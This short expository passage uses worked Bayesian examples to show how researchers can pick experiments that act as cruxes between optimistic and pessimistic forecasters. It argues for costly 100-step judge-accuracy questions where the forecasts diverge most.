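An experiment can still be useful when both sides forecast the same result. Suppose the optimist thinks the claim is 70% likely to be true and the pessimist thinks it is 20% likely. The optimist gives the experiment a 60% chance of success if the claim is true and 30% if it is false, while the pessimist gives 80% and 45%. Both then expect success about half the time, so they have nothing to bet on. Yet a success would raise the optimist's confidence in the claim to 82% and the pessimist's to 31%. An outcome can be a crux for someone who considers it more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, even if nobody else's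 forecast differs. Christiano and Yudkowsky were looking for bets, so they would have passed over this experiment.

Researchers can look for a more useful test by asking for forecasts before they choose the questions. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist both expect judges to be 90% accurate when arguments have five steps. At 20 steps the optimist expects 88% and the pessimist 82%, and at 100 steps they expect 85% and 60%. The 100-step questions are then the best ones to use because the forecasts differ most there, even though these questions will be the most expensive to write and check. If theorists already agree about most of the cheap tests, as Soares says, researchers will probably have to pay for questions like these to find out who is right.
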